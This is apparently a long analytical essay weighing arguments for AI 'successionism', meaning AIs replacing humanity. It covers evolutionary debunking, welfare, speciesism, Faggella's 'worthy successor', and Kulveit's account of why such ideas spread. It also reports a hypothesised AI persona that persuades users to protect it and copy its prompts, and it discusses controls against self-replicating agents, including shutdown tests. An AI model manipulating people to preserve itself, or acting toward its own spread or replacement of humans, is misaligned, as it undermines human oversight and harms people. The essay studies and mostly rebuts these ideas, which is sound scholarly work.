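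A successionist can also use evolution against the critics. Perhaps we want humanity to survive only because caring for our own kind helped our ancestors leave descendants, in which case that desire isn't evidence of what matters. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which undermines the justification for a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, gives the example of cult members who discover that they think their leader is great only because someone brainwashed them. They then have no reason to believe in the leader's greatness, though Kahane stresses that debunking a belief doesn't show it to be false.

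The successionist's factual premise is weaker than it looks. Natural selection explains quite well why people favour their children and allies. It explains concern for all of humanity less directly, because our ancestors lived in small groups and had little to gain by helping people far away. That wider concern probably owes a good deal to culture and reasoning as well.

The philosopher Sharon Street developed the best-known general argument of this kind. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has influenced our whole system of values. A creature that saw danger as a reason to jump off a cliff, or kinship as a reason to attack its young, would have left few descendants. Her target is value realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of everyone's attitudes, including those they would have after careful reflection.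 Realists have two options, and Street thinks both are bad:

- They can say that natural selection had nothing to do with these independent truths. Our values are then probably mostly wrong, just as a boat that drifts with the wind and tides probably won't reach Bermuda. Thinking harder wouldn't correct the course, because we can test our values only against other values that natural selection has also influenced.
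- They can say that natural selection led us toward the truths because knowing them helped our ancestors survive. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation. People who felt they should return favours did better because they returned favours. Adding that returning favours really is good explains nothing further.

Street concludes that realism is false, but not that nothing matters. She thinks value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things. On one version of this view, we have reason to value something if we would still value it after scrutinizing it in light of everything else we value. Breaking a bone is bad for us, even though evolution explains why we think so. Our attachment to humanity could pass the same test, and the fact that it evolved wouldn't count against it.

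Street's argument also applies to successionists. Sutton's suggestion that we should be proud of AIs as our offspring appeals to parental feeling, one of the clearest products of natural selection. Street lists the belief that we owe more to our own children than to strangers among the judgements that evolution explains. Successionists who want a future full of happy AIs rely on the belief that pleasure is good and suffering is bad. An animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants, and Kahane argues that if evolution can explain any value belief, it can explain this one.

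In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that evolution explains our partiality to ourselves and our relatives but not Sidgwick's principle that everyone's good matters equally. They think the ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but that it also let people discover some truths that don't help them survive. If they are right, some successionists could dismiss any special concern for humans as a product of evolution while keeping an equal concern for all minds.

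Kahane replies that the principle of equal concern doesn't specify what is good for anyone. It gives no guidance without beliefs about pleasure and suffering, and evolution easily explains those beliefs. He also points out that escaping a debunking argument adds nothing to the case for a belief. Successionists who value something remote from ordinary human concerns, such as complexity, therefore still need a reason to value it, even if evolution doesn't explain why they do.

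Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, adds that pure egoism escapes debunking at least as easily as equal concern does, because natural selection favoured people who helped their relatives as well as themselves. He also thinks special concern for relatives could resist debunking if its defenders are allowed to appeal to self-evidence, as defenders of equal concern do.

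Even so, Crisp leans toward impartiality. He imagines one planet where rational beings sacrifice value for no reason, and another where they readily give up their own good for the sake of others. The first group seems less rational to him. This is the best support for successionists in the debate, because it suggests that "they are us" is a weaker reason to prefer humans than "this would do more good" is to prefer an alternative. But under equal concern, every human life would still count in full. We might have to give weight to AIs that can suffer or be happy, but it wouldn't follow that they should replace us.

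### Critics who rely on evolution

Opponents of successionism sometimes draw moral conclusions from evolution too. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* objects that helping to bring about our own extinction "makes little sense on evolutionary terms, let alone moral ones". The evolutionary part is true if it means that such behaviour would leave no descendants. But monks and nuns usually leave no descendants either, and that isn't a reason to object to their way of life, so the objection must rest on its moral part.

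The biologist Edward O. Wilson suggested in *On Human Nature* (1978) that a new ethics might start from the survival of human genes as a "cardinal value". This value would not rule out successionism, because genes can survive without people. If machines kept a freezer full of human DNA and copied it regularly after everyone had died, they would preserve our genes but little that anyone cares about.

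Natural selection can explain why people have eyes and why they fear death, but it doesn't show that anyone has a purpose, so it doesn't support the looser claim, made by others, that survival is our purpose. If the purpose of human life were to leave descendants, few people would have lived better than the Dutch sperm donor who had fathered at least 550 children by 2023. A court ordered him to stop that year out of concern that the children might struggle to cope with having hundreds of half-siblings.

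Critics also cannot argue that humans should stay in charge because evolution put them there. If evolutionary success gave a species the right to rule, AI would gain that right by outcompeting humans.

Shapiro appeals to evolution without making the mistake of inferring from it whether humans should be replaced. He says that humans have an inherited drive to survive, but uses this only to predict that they won't pay for their own replacement.

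Critics have a simpler argument that doesn't depend on evolution. Most people want to go on living, and they care about their children, their friends and the things they have started. Killing them would take all of this away. The argument needs the value premise that what happens to people matters, but Sutton seems to accept something like it when he says that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

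## Arguments for a worthy successor that do not rest on evolution

A successionist who openly starts from a value doesn't have to cross the is-ought gap, and can leave evolution out altogether. The simplest case of this kind concerns how good AIs' lives could be:

1. Welfare counts equally, whoever has it.
2. We should choose the future that contains the most welfare.
3. AIs could have far more welfare than humans could with the same resources.
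4. Therefore, if AIs need the resources that humans use, we should let AIs replace us.

In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery (2025) agrees that utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much welfare they produce, leads to roughly this conclusion, but she rejects it.

Many people already accept the reasoning behind the third premise, though the premise itself can seem far-fetched. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers the common view that human lives matter more than other animals' lives because our pleasures and pains are richer. On that view, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person might matter much more than a person. Likewise, if humans matter more because we are better at reasoning, a machine that reasons vastly better than a person might also matter much more.

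### Whether AIs would feel anything

If AIs have no experiences, then on most accounts a universe populated only by AIs would contain no welfare. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

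Some people who doubt that AI systems are conscious point out that these systems lack autopoiesis, the process by which a living cell keeps building and maintaining itself. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2026), Schwitzgebel replies that he doesn't see why consciousness would require autopoiesis, and describes a simple AI system that would have it. Asking AI systems whether they are conscious won't settle the question. Language models learned to write from people who describe their feelings, so a model could describe feelings whether or not it had any.

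Doubt about whether AIs would be conscious doesn't by itself defeat the argument. Suppose AIs have a 10% chance of being conscious and, if conscious, would have 100 times as much welfare as humans. The expected welfare of an AI future is then ten times that of a human one.

But doubt about whether AIs are conscious is a very good reason to wait before replacing humanity with them. If the future could last a billion years, spending the first thousand finding out would use up only a millionth of it, while replacing humanity with machines that felt nothing would lose all the welfare it could contain. A successionist who cares only about total welfare should therefore be extremely patient, unlike effective accelerationists.

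### Creating good lives and ending existing ones

Suppose someone painlessly killed the 1,000 people on an island, whose lives each contain 80 units of welfare, and replaced them with 1,000 AIs whose lives each contain 100 units. Total welfare would rise from 80,000 to 100,000 units, so the replacement would be acceptable under the second premise, but most people would call it mass murder.

People who object to replacing humans with AIs would say that ending a good life is much worse than not creating one. A couple who decide not to have a child do no wrong to anyone, even if the child would have been happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If he is right, AIs that don't exist yet have no claim on us to create them, whereas people who are alive have a very strong claim not to be killed.

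This argument works against any successionist who would accept killing people, but less well if humanity dies out because people stop having children. Future humans don't exist yet either, so on Narveson's view they have no more claim to be created than future AIs do. Someone who wants humanity to continue for another million years needs a different reason, such as what people alive now want for their descendants.

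The argument also assumes that AIs need what humans use. If the island had room for both groups, keeping both would give 180,000 units, more than replacement would. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so AIs that could travel between them would give up almost nothing by leaving us the Sun. Someone who replied to Panickssery suggested a similar bargain, in which people with ordinary values would get everything within a billion light years and transhumanists would get the rest. Another respondent objected that sharing out space doesn't settle every conflict, because if one group raises its children in a way that another considers cruel, distance doesn't make that acceptable.

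A strict utilitarian would still want the AIs to have the Sun eventually, because even a tiny gain counts. But the argument then depends entirely on the second premise, and few people believe that a slightly larger total would justify taking everything from everyone alive.

The utilitarian also counts consent only so far as it affects welfare. Governments sometimes take property without the owners' agreement, for example to build a railway, but they normally pay for it. Nobody can compensate people for their own extinction. It's hard to say whose agreement would be enough, since eight billion people won't all agree and children can't give informed consent. That difficulty counts against replacing everyone at once, but less against changes that people can accept or refuse individually.

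### The charge of speciesism

The word behind Larry Page's reported insult to Elon Musk dates from the 1970s, as *Science and Speciesism* recounts. It became well known through the philosopher Peter Singer, who defined speciesism as a bias in favour of one's own species. Applied to AI, the charge becomes an argument:

1. It is wrong to give a being's interests less weight just because of its species.
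2. People who insist on a human future give AIs' interests less weight just because AIs aren't human.
3. Therefore it is wrong to insist on a human future.

The second premise is true of some people. Anyone who would let a conscious AI suffer terribly to spare a human a mild headache, merely because the AI wasn't human, would find that choice hard to justify. But people can insist on a human future and still give AIs' interests equal weight, because equal weight doesn't require humans to let AIs replace them.

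Singer's principle also undercuts the popular successionist claim that AIs should rule because they are more intelligent. In a passage quoted in *Speciesism and the idea of equality* (Steinbock, 1978), Singer writes that the claim to equality does not depend on intelligence, moral capacity or physical strength. He was defending equality among humans, and then extended it to animals. If intelligence gives a professor's pain no more weight than a toddler's, it gives a superintelligent AI's pain no more weight than a human's. The charge of speciesism can therefore support equal treatment of AIs, but not their rule over humans on the grounds of intelligence.

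### Williams's defence of the human prejudice

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams rejects the first premise. He argues that nothing is important or unimportant to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Critics of speciesism often assume that people who favour humans must think humans are important to the universe, but Williams replies that favouring humans need only express that they are important to us.

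He then considers whether this is a prejudice like racism. Racists who had to justify themselves rarely gave "he's black" as their whole reason. They added false claims, such as that black people were less intelligent. But we treat "it's a human being" as a reason in itself. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Since we don't rely on a false claim about their abilities, disproving one wouldn't change what we do.

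Williams also attacks the idea of an impartial observer who feels all the suffering in the world equally. He thinks anyone who experienced this for a moment would want to destroy the planet. This is a fair objection to someone who counts only suffering. But successionists usually count happiness too, and an observer who also felt all the world's joy might want to preserve the planet.

His last example is close to the debate about AI. Benevolent, reasonable aliens arrive who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to remove our prejudices painlessly, along with as much of our culture as they find destabilising. Some humans want to join them on principle, and others resist in the name of humanity. Williams says the resisters are appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already use whenever we help someone because they are human. According to Speaking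 of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), he thought "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left to ask.

A racist could ask the same question. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against several such objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and that species membership is arbitrary. Williams admits that loyalty to a group can involve coercion and lies. He also notes that people tend to condemn this loyalty in dominant groups and accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans now have nearly all the power over AI systems, but in the future that successionists want, humans would be the subordinate group, and their loyalty to each other would look much more like self-defence.

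Williams's argument justifies refusing a request to step aside, but not ignoring AIs or mistreating whoever makes the request. He says that with other animals, the only question for us is how we should treat them, because they can't argue with us about it. That would not be the only question with his aliens, or with AIs that understood and cared about reasons.

### Preferring one's own

Panickssery prefers her own kind, but she doesn't claim that only biological humans have value, which she agrees would be hard to justify. She wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels similarly about humanity.

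Panickssery calls this preference hardwired. One reader replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He's right that an instinct isn't a justification, but most people still endorse her preference after thinking about it, and acting on it needn't hurt anyone.

A harder objection is that humans 10,000 years from now may have no more in common with us than AIs would. For someone who feels no attachment to such distant descendants, partiality gives no reason to prefer them to AIs. People could also grow attached to AIs. The same reader said that before accepting any successor, he would want to meet it and find that it delighted him as a child at play does. If people came to love some AIs in that way, partiality would give them a reason to want those AIs to flourish, but not to want their own children gone.

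Successionists can also use partiality against its defenders. If people may pursue what they prefer without justifying it to anyone, then so may an engineer who prefers a future of machines. But although partiality can justify refusing to be replaced, it can't justify replacing others. A parent's preference for her own family allows her to save her own child first from a fire, but not to set fire to the neighbours' house.

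### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella's argument differs from the welfare argument because he doesn't think happiness is all that matters. At the New York symposium, as Vox reported, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that AI might carry the flame much further, and create kinds of value that we can't imagine. Put as premises, his case is roughly this:

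1. What matters most is consciousness and the growth of what he calls "potentia".
2. AI could carry both much further than humans can.
3. Whatever can carry them furthest should control the future.
4. Therefore we should try to build such an AI and, once it exists, hand the future to it.

Faggella's two main criteria for a worthy successor are that it is conscious and that it can keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He calls the second ability autopoiesis, a term he uses more loosely than biologists do. A powerful AI would fail to qualify if it felt nothing, or if it spent eternity on a single pointless task. So by Faggella's standard, nobody should hand power to an AI merely because it is more capable than we are.

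In the torch metaphor, passing on the flame is no reason to put out the first torch, because both can keep burning. Consciousness also isn't a single thing that moves from one carrier to the next. When a woman dies, her experiences end, and other people's continuing experiences don't make up for her loss.

Samuel objected in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. Faggella could accept the first part, since a conscious AI would also be someone and would have a claim to consideration. But he would still need to explain why its claim outweighs everyone else's. His third premise doesn't explain this, because being superior at something doesn't give anyone a right to take over.

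### Whether potentia is evolutionary progress under another name

"Potentia" is a term from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Faggella uses it for all the powers by which living things keep themselves going, from shells and wings to language and science, including powers that don't exist yet.

Potentia differs from fitness because a lineage can lose powers while adapting, as cave fish lost their sight while becoming better suited to the dark. Potentia doesn't require an evolutionary history either, because engineers could give an AI powers that no ancestor had. In that sense it is a value independent of evolution. But ranking snails, dogs, humans and future AIs by their powers produces much the same order as the old idea of evolutionary progress, and leaves the same question of why those at the top should matter more than those at the bottom.

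Faggella might answer that powers are valuable because they help things survive. Music would then rank low, and bacteria would rank very high, since they have survived for more than three billion years and can live on almost anything, including iron and hydrogen. He might instead answer that powers are valuable because they make things like music, friendship and understanding possible. Those things would then be what matters, and potentia would only be a means to them. It would also be a means to terrible things, because the same growth in ability that gave us music gave us torture. Either way, Faggella needs another value besides potentia to tell good powers from bad ones.

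Some technologists propose complexity as the ultimate value instead. One standard measure of a text's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. By that measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare, and so would be more valuable. Potentia avoids this problem because it has no formula, but without a formula nobody can use it to decide which of two AIs is worthier.

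Faggella's better argument is that we may be as unable to imagine the best things a future mind could experience as a snail is to imagine friendship. Keeping the world as it is forever might therefore mean missing most of what is good. We can still make some moral judgements about inhuman futures, since we can tell that agony would be bad for even a very strange creature. The writer Erik Hoel goes too far when he denies this in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. But if we couldn't recognise the new values, we also couldn't check that an AI had them before giving it control. Our ignorance is a reason to keep options open, and permanently handing over the future would close most of them.

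A looser sense of "successor" might avoid the problem. In an episode of Faggella's podcast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the successor as a wiser civilisation that uses AI. Humans could belong to such a civilisation, so it would succeed our present one without replacing us.

### Gradual change and abrupt replacement

Panickssery would accept even very large changes to humanity if they were gradual enough. She accepts a story in which chimps slowly evolve into humans, and each generation comes from the one before and approves of it. (Our actual ancestors weren't chimps, but this doesn't affect her point.) In a second story, chimps raise llamas for meat until the llamas become very clever and morally good. The llamas then peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She rejects this story, however good the llamas are.

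The stories differ in speed, in descent and in whether those affected agreed. Speed matters least, since it would have been no better if the llamas had taken a thousand years to sterilise the chimps. Panickssery also says she might accept a simulation that ran her family's future evolution at enormous speed, if everyone in it was as real as we are and lived a full life. Descent explains why she cares about one outcome more than the other. But even to someone who doesn't share her preference, the llamas' conduct is wrong because the chimps didn't consent.

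Approval at every step isn't enough to make a successor worthy, though. Suppose parents can choose to make their children 1% less capable of grief. Each generation has good reason to do so, since grief is painful and the difference is too small to notice. After 300 generations, people have only about 5% of our capacity for grief, and parents who lose a child are back at work that afternoon, feeling fine. Hardly anyone today would choose that future, even though every generation approved its own step towards it. The same could happen with AI if each generation handed over a few more decisions than the last.

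If each generation had to approve of the whole sequence of steps and not just the next one, a bishop in 1300 would have vetoed a future England in which most people never go to church. Few of us think he should have had that veto. People also change their minds in ways they are later glad of, and at forty someone may value a life that would have horrified her at twenty.

Gradual change doesn't guarantee a good result, but it has more modest advantages. Everyone alive gets to live out their life, and people can see the early results before deciding whether to continue. Abrupt replacement offers neither, because the people who would object to the result are no longer there.

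### What the evolutionary description adds

None of these arguments requires AI to be a step in evolution, though moral and evolutionary claims easily appear together, as in Faggella's interview with the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees considers humanity a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a later form of intelligence, and the episode's title attributes to him the view that we should step aside if the machines are conscious. The moral argument depends only on the machines being conscious.

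Evolution does provide some evidence for Faggella's point about our ignorance, since minds can evolve to enjoy things that their distant ancestors could not. Regarding AI as a cultural descendant may also make people more partial to it.

Evolution supports the charge of speciesism less well when the charge concerns AI than when it concerns animals. Darwin's theory is a good argument against drawing a sharp moral line between humans and other animals, because an unbroken chain of parents and children connects us to our common ancestor with chimps, and any dividing line along it would be arbitrary. No such chain connects us to an AI model, so people who think AIs deserve moral consideration have to argue from what AIs can feel or want, not from where they came from.

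## How the evolutionary description affects attitudes toward AI risk

Evolutionary language can push people's feelings about AI in opposite directions, even where it adds nothing to the argument. People who hear that AI is the next step in evolution may conclude that losing control to it would be natural and resistance futile, while those who hear that AI is like an invasive species, or that natural selection favours it over humans, may want strict limits on it.

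Hans Moravec is an example of the first effect. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay of October 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes him as saying that he is "not as alarmed as many" because he considers future machines our progeny. Kulveit also quotes Richard Sutton, who says that we don't treat our children "as machines that must be controlled" and that AI will be no different. Hendrycks, too, describes AI in evolutionary terms, as do Müller and his colleagues, but they all conclude that people need to control it more tightly.

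A comparison can also direct attention to some remedies and away from others. Countries deal with invasive species by inspecting cargo and killing the first arrivals, so people who picture AI as an invasive species will readily think of banning systems that copy themselves. They may think less about managers handing decisions to AI one by one, which involves no copying. An alarming evolutionary description can even make people give up. Hendrycks proposes safeguards, but a reader who remembers only his claim that selection favours selfish AI may decide they are pointless.

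### Why successionist ideas might spread

Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but his essay is mostly about why it might spread whether or not it is true. His explanation starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument that it could escape human control, and they also want to think of themselves as good people. An engineer who believes both "I am a good person" and "my work may help to kill everyone" has a strong motive to revise one of these beliefs.

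He lists other sources of discomfort that also affect people outside the industry. Expecting machines to make our abilities obsolete is sad, and thinking about extinction is frightening. People also want to be on the winning side of history. After centuries in which technology has mostly made life better, it is hard to accept that the next technology might not.

People constantly combine and alter ideas, and Kulveit expects the versions that relieve this discomfort to spread. Successionism relieves a lot of it. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, then the engineers who build it are heroes, those who resist it are on the losing side, and the end of human control is a happy event. Successionism can draw on existing ideas, including contempt for human failings, the charge of speciesism and the idea of AIs as our children. Claims of inevitability are especially useful because nobody can be much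 to blame for something that would have happened anyway. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it.

Kulveit adds that AI systems may spread such ideas themselves. A chatbot persona that convinces people it is conscious may get them to protect it and copy its prompts, so personas that talk about partnership between humans and AI could become more common. Companies counteract this by training their models to seem harmless and content. He thinks the overall effect is unclear.

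This explanation is also evolutionary, but the things that spread are ideas instead of AI systems. The evidence for it is weak, because Kulveit's quotations show that these ideas exist but not that anyone adopted them to feel better. He acknowledges that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the discomfort. An engineer can instead believe that the risk is low, or that responsible people should build AI first.

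### The same story about belief in AI risk

The most damaging objection in the comments on Kulveit's essay was that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. The reader who raised it added that it is bad form to explain an opponent's psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the ideas surrounding AI doom and had notes for an essay on them.

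One reader wondered whether being almost certain of disaster is comforting, because further bad news then hurts less and no one person's failure decides the outcome. Another passed on the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of the belief's appeal is the feeling of having a secret, very important insight.

If such a story fits both beliefs equally well, it is no reason to reject either. A comforting belief can be true, as when a patient is relieved to hear that a lump is harmless. Kulveit answered that successionism still needs a special explanation, because it doesn't help anyone predict events or cooperate, and hardly any philosophers endorse the forms he discusses. But a shortage of good arguments for a view doesn't show that people hold it because of discomfort. Another reader suggested that most successionists simply assume progress is good and never feel the fear or sadness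 Kulveit describes.

Kulveit makes one testable prediction, that the discomfort will be strongest among people who are socially closest to the development of very advanced AI. If that discomfort drives successionism, the view should be more common among them than among similar engineers elsewhere. However, people who already like the idea of a machine future may be more likely to apply to AI companies, so researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined one and again a few years later.

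### Experiments on metaphors

Psychologists have tested whether a metaphor can change which policies people support. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about crime in an invented city. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both. Among those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed social reforms. Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them.

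In a second experiment, changing a single word produced a similar gap, 71% against 54%. The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. When people chose which aspect of the city's crime problem to investigate, the metaphor affected their choice if it came at the start of the report but not at the end.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then failed to find the effect in four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people. They added a group who read only that crime was a "problem", and the choice of word made no difference in any experiment. In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after reading, people moved toward enforcement whichever version they read, so the shift apparently came from reading about crime rather than from the metaphor.

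Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion had changed. People in their earlier research had seen neighbourhood watch programmes as closer to enforcement, but by 2014 people saw these programmes as closer to social reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified this option, the combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and a new one of their own showed a gap of about five percentage points in the expected direction. Under the old classification, the gap had been in the opposite direction.

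Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results could make many failed hypotheses look correct, so another of their new experiments is better evidence. In it, 521 people chose between police patrols and educational reform, with no ambiguous option. Of those who read about a beast, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who read about a virus. That eight-point gap is less than half the size of the original one, and much smaller than the 22-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists a successful 2016 German-language replication by Christmann and Göhring. These results suggest that a metaphor can shift opinions slightly under some conditions, and that the first experiment made the effect look too large.

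The closest test involving AI concerns human-like language. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others referred to the mechanisms behind them. The researchers compared participants' opinions before and after reading on thirteen measures, including fear of losing control to AI and expectations that it would replace workers. The results favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference on twelve measures and were inconclusive on the thirteenth.

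Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society. They also had less confidence in safety testing, though this result is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after they read the articles. It was unclear whether they became more afraid of losing control.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. The phrase "next step in evolution" is partly style, but it also implies that AI's rise is natural and will have consequences whatever people do. Readers who take it as a claim about the future might therefore respond more strongly than the readers in this experiment did to words like "think", while those who take it as a figure of speech might not respond at all.

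### Making peace with what seems inevitable

People often come to like an outcome more when they think it is likely. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people in California in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each person read one of five invented expert forecasts, ranging from a clear Al Gore win to a clear George W. Bush win, and then rated how desirable each man's victory would be. Republicans rated a Gore victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, and a Bush victory as less desirable when it seemed less likely. Democrats adjusted their ratings in the same way, though the rise in their ratings of a Bush victory could have been due to chance. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

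In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. They objected less to a very large increase when it was more likely, and were less keen on a very large decrease when it was less likely. The likelihood of a very small change had no effect on how they rated it. So people seem to rationalise an outcome only if they have something at stake.

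This fits Kulveit's suggestion that people close to AI development would feel the most pressure. It also suggests that calling AI's succession inevitable could make it more acceptable without giving anyone a reason to want it. But students who expected a large increase still preferred a decrease, so they had become less opposed to the increase without welcoming it. People's reactions to a higher bill are also a poor guide to how they would respond to the prospect of extinction.

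People also seem to rationalise an expected change more once it arrives. Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies of this effect. People in San Francisco rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. Laurin found the same pattern with a smoking ban in Ontario and with Donald Trump's presidency. Some people who now oppose AI taking over more decisions may therefore come to accept it if it happens, and their approval would be weak evidence that the change was good.

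People can also respond in the opposite way and value a freedom more because someone threatens it, which psychologists call reactance. They tend to rationalise a restriction that is certain and resist one they might still avoid. By this reasoning, people could rationalise being replaced if they are told "AI will replace us" and resist it if they are told "AI may replace us unless we act", whether or not either sentence mentions evolution.

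The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo came across a similar attitude soon after moving to San Francisco. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he was more afraid that everyone might die. Teslo writes that such views aren't unusual there. This is an anecdote about one man and a newcomer's impression of a city. The developer was also resigned rather than pleased, and the remarks Teslo quotes don't mention evolution.

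### How to test the evolutionary description

No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to the description of AI as humanity's evolutionary successor. Surveys help little because they usually ask about related subjects. In autumn 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That suggests little enthusiasm for being replaced, but people could give this answer because they feared for their jobs. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, also connects fears of replacement with people's livelihoods. Someone who says that AI will "replace humans" may therefore mean only that it will take jobs,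 such as those in call centres.

A good experiment would give everyone the same facts about AI and change only the description. One group would read that AI is the next step in evolution, another that it resembles an invasive species, and another that natural selection may favour selfish AI systems. A control group would read about a powerful new technology. Half of each group would be told that the outcome was inevitable, and the other half that it depended on what people decided. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether readers were responding to the evolutionary description or to the idea that the outcome was inevitable.

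Afterwards, participants would answer separate questions about how likely humans are to lose control, how bad that would be, and whether anyone could prevent it. The questions would be separate because a person can become more worried and more resigned at the same time, and a single question about attitudes to AI would not measure both. Participants would also say whether they support a ban on AI systems that copy themselves, and could give part of their payment to a group campaigning for one.

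The experiment would need about 6,400 people, 1,600 for each of the four descriptions. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference if support for the ban were 50% in one group and 55% in another. Asking participants again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

A smaller experiment could test Kulveit's explanation. Researchers would ask some AI developers to write about the harm their work might do, and others to write about an ordinary workday. Both groups would then rate an essay that welcomed AI as our successor. If the essay relieves discomfort, the first group should like it more. Repeating the experiment with safety researchers and an essay predicting doom would test the critics' claim that the explanation applies to both sides.

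### Precaution and its costs

Evolutionary arguments for alarm about AI have already led to policy proposals. Müller and colleagues base theirs on the precautionary principle as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration. They go further, arguing that because some experts think society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They also find it alarming that they and Hendrycks reached similar conclusions.

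This agreement is weak evidence, because both reasoned from the theory of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich used the same theory and were much less worried. Boudry also questions whose expertise should count. He thinks psychologists and biologists know more than AI researchers about where drives come from, and that AI researchers tend to assume a very intelligent system would have drives like an animal's.

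His main objection is that people who follow the precautionary principle weigh the dangers of a new technology but not the dangers of doing without it. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil fuel pollution, and to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that could have prevented blindness in children who lacked vitamin A. AI might likewise help cure diseases, so delaying it could lead to deaths.

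This objection works well against the rule of planning for the worst. One of Kulveit's readers argued that humans will probably destroy themselves without powerful AI, so stopping its development might lead to the worst outcome. The rule would then require both stopping and continuing development. The Rio wording is more modest because it covers only cost-effective measures, and identifying those requires counting the costs.

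Boudry accepts that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for special caution. If the experts who fear such a catastrophe are right, he writes, even permanent bliss would not be worth the gamble. Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating agents, and the case for that ban doesn't depend on the worst-case rule. A ban that cost $10 billion a year would be worth having if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show how people who disagree about how alarming evolvable AI is can support the same measure. A general halt to AI research would cost far more, so it would need a much larger reduction in risk to justify it.

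### Thresholds for evolvable AI

Rana and Singh want regulators to replace general warnings with an assessment of each system. They propose changing the question from how capable a model is to "Can this system become a lineage?" An assessor would look for five things:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without human help
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
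- whether the system can vary, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning itself
- whether rewards, test scores, users' attention or the market favour some variants over others
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud computing or robots

The first four correspond closely to reproduction and Lewontin's conditions. The fifth concerns how far an evolving system could spread and what harm it could do.

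Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to keep ancestry records showing which prompts, memories and model parts each version came from. Before release, developers would have to show that a system couldn't obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. They cite Continual Harness, an agent that can revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run, as a reason for urgency.

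These rules are much easier to enforce than a warning about a new stage of evolution. For example, an inspector can check whether an agent can rent a server. But most of the rules are prohibitions, and there is no scale for measuring the five properties. A team of office agents that start other agents, pass on instructions and compete on test scores might show all five to some extent. So would many harmless products, so an assessment would need to specify how much of each property is too much.

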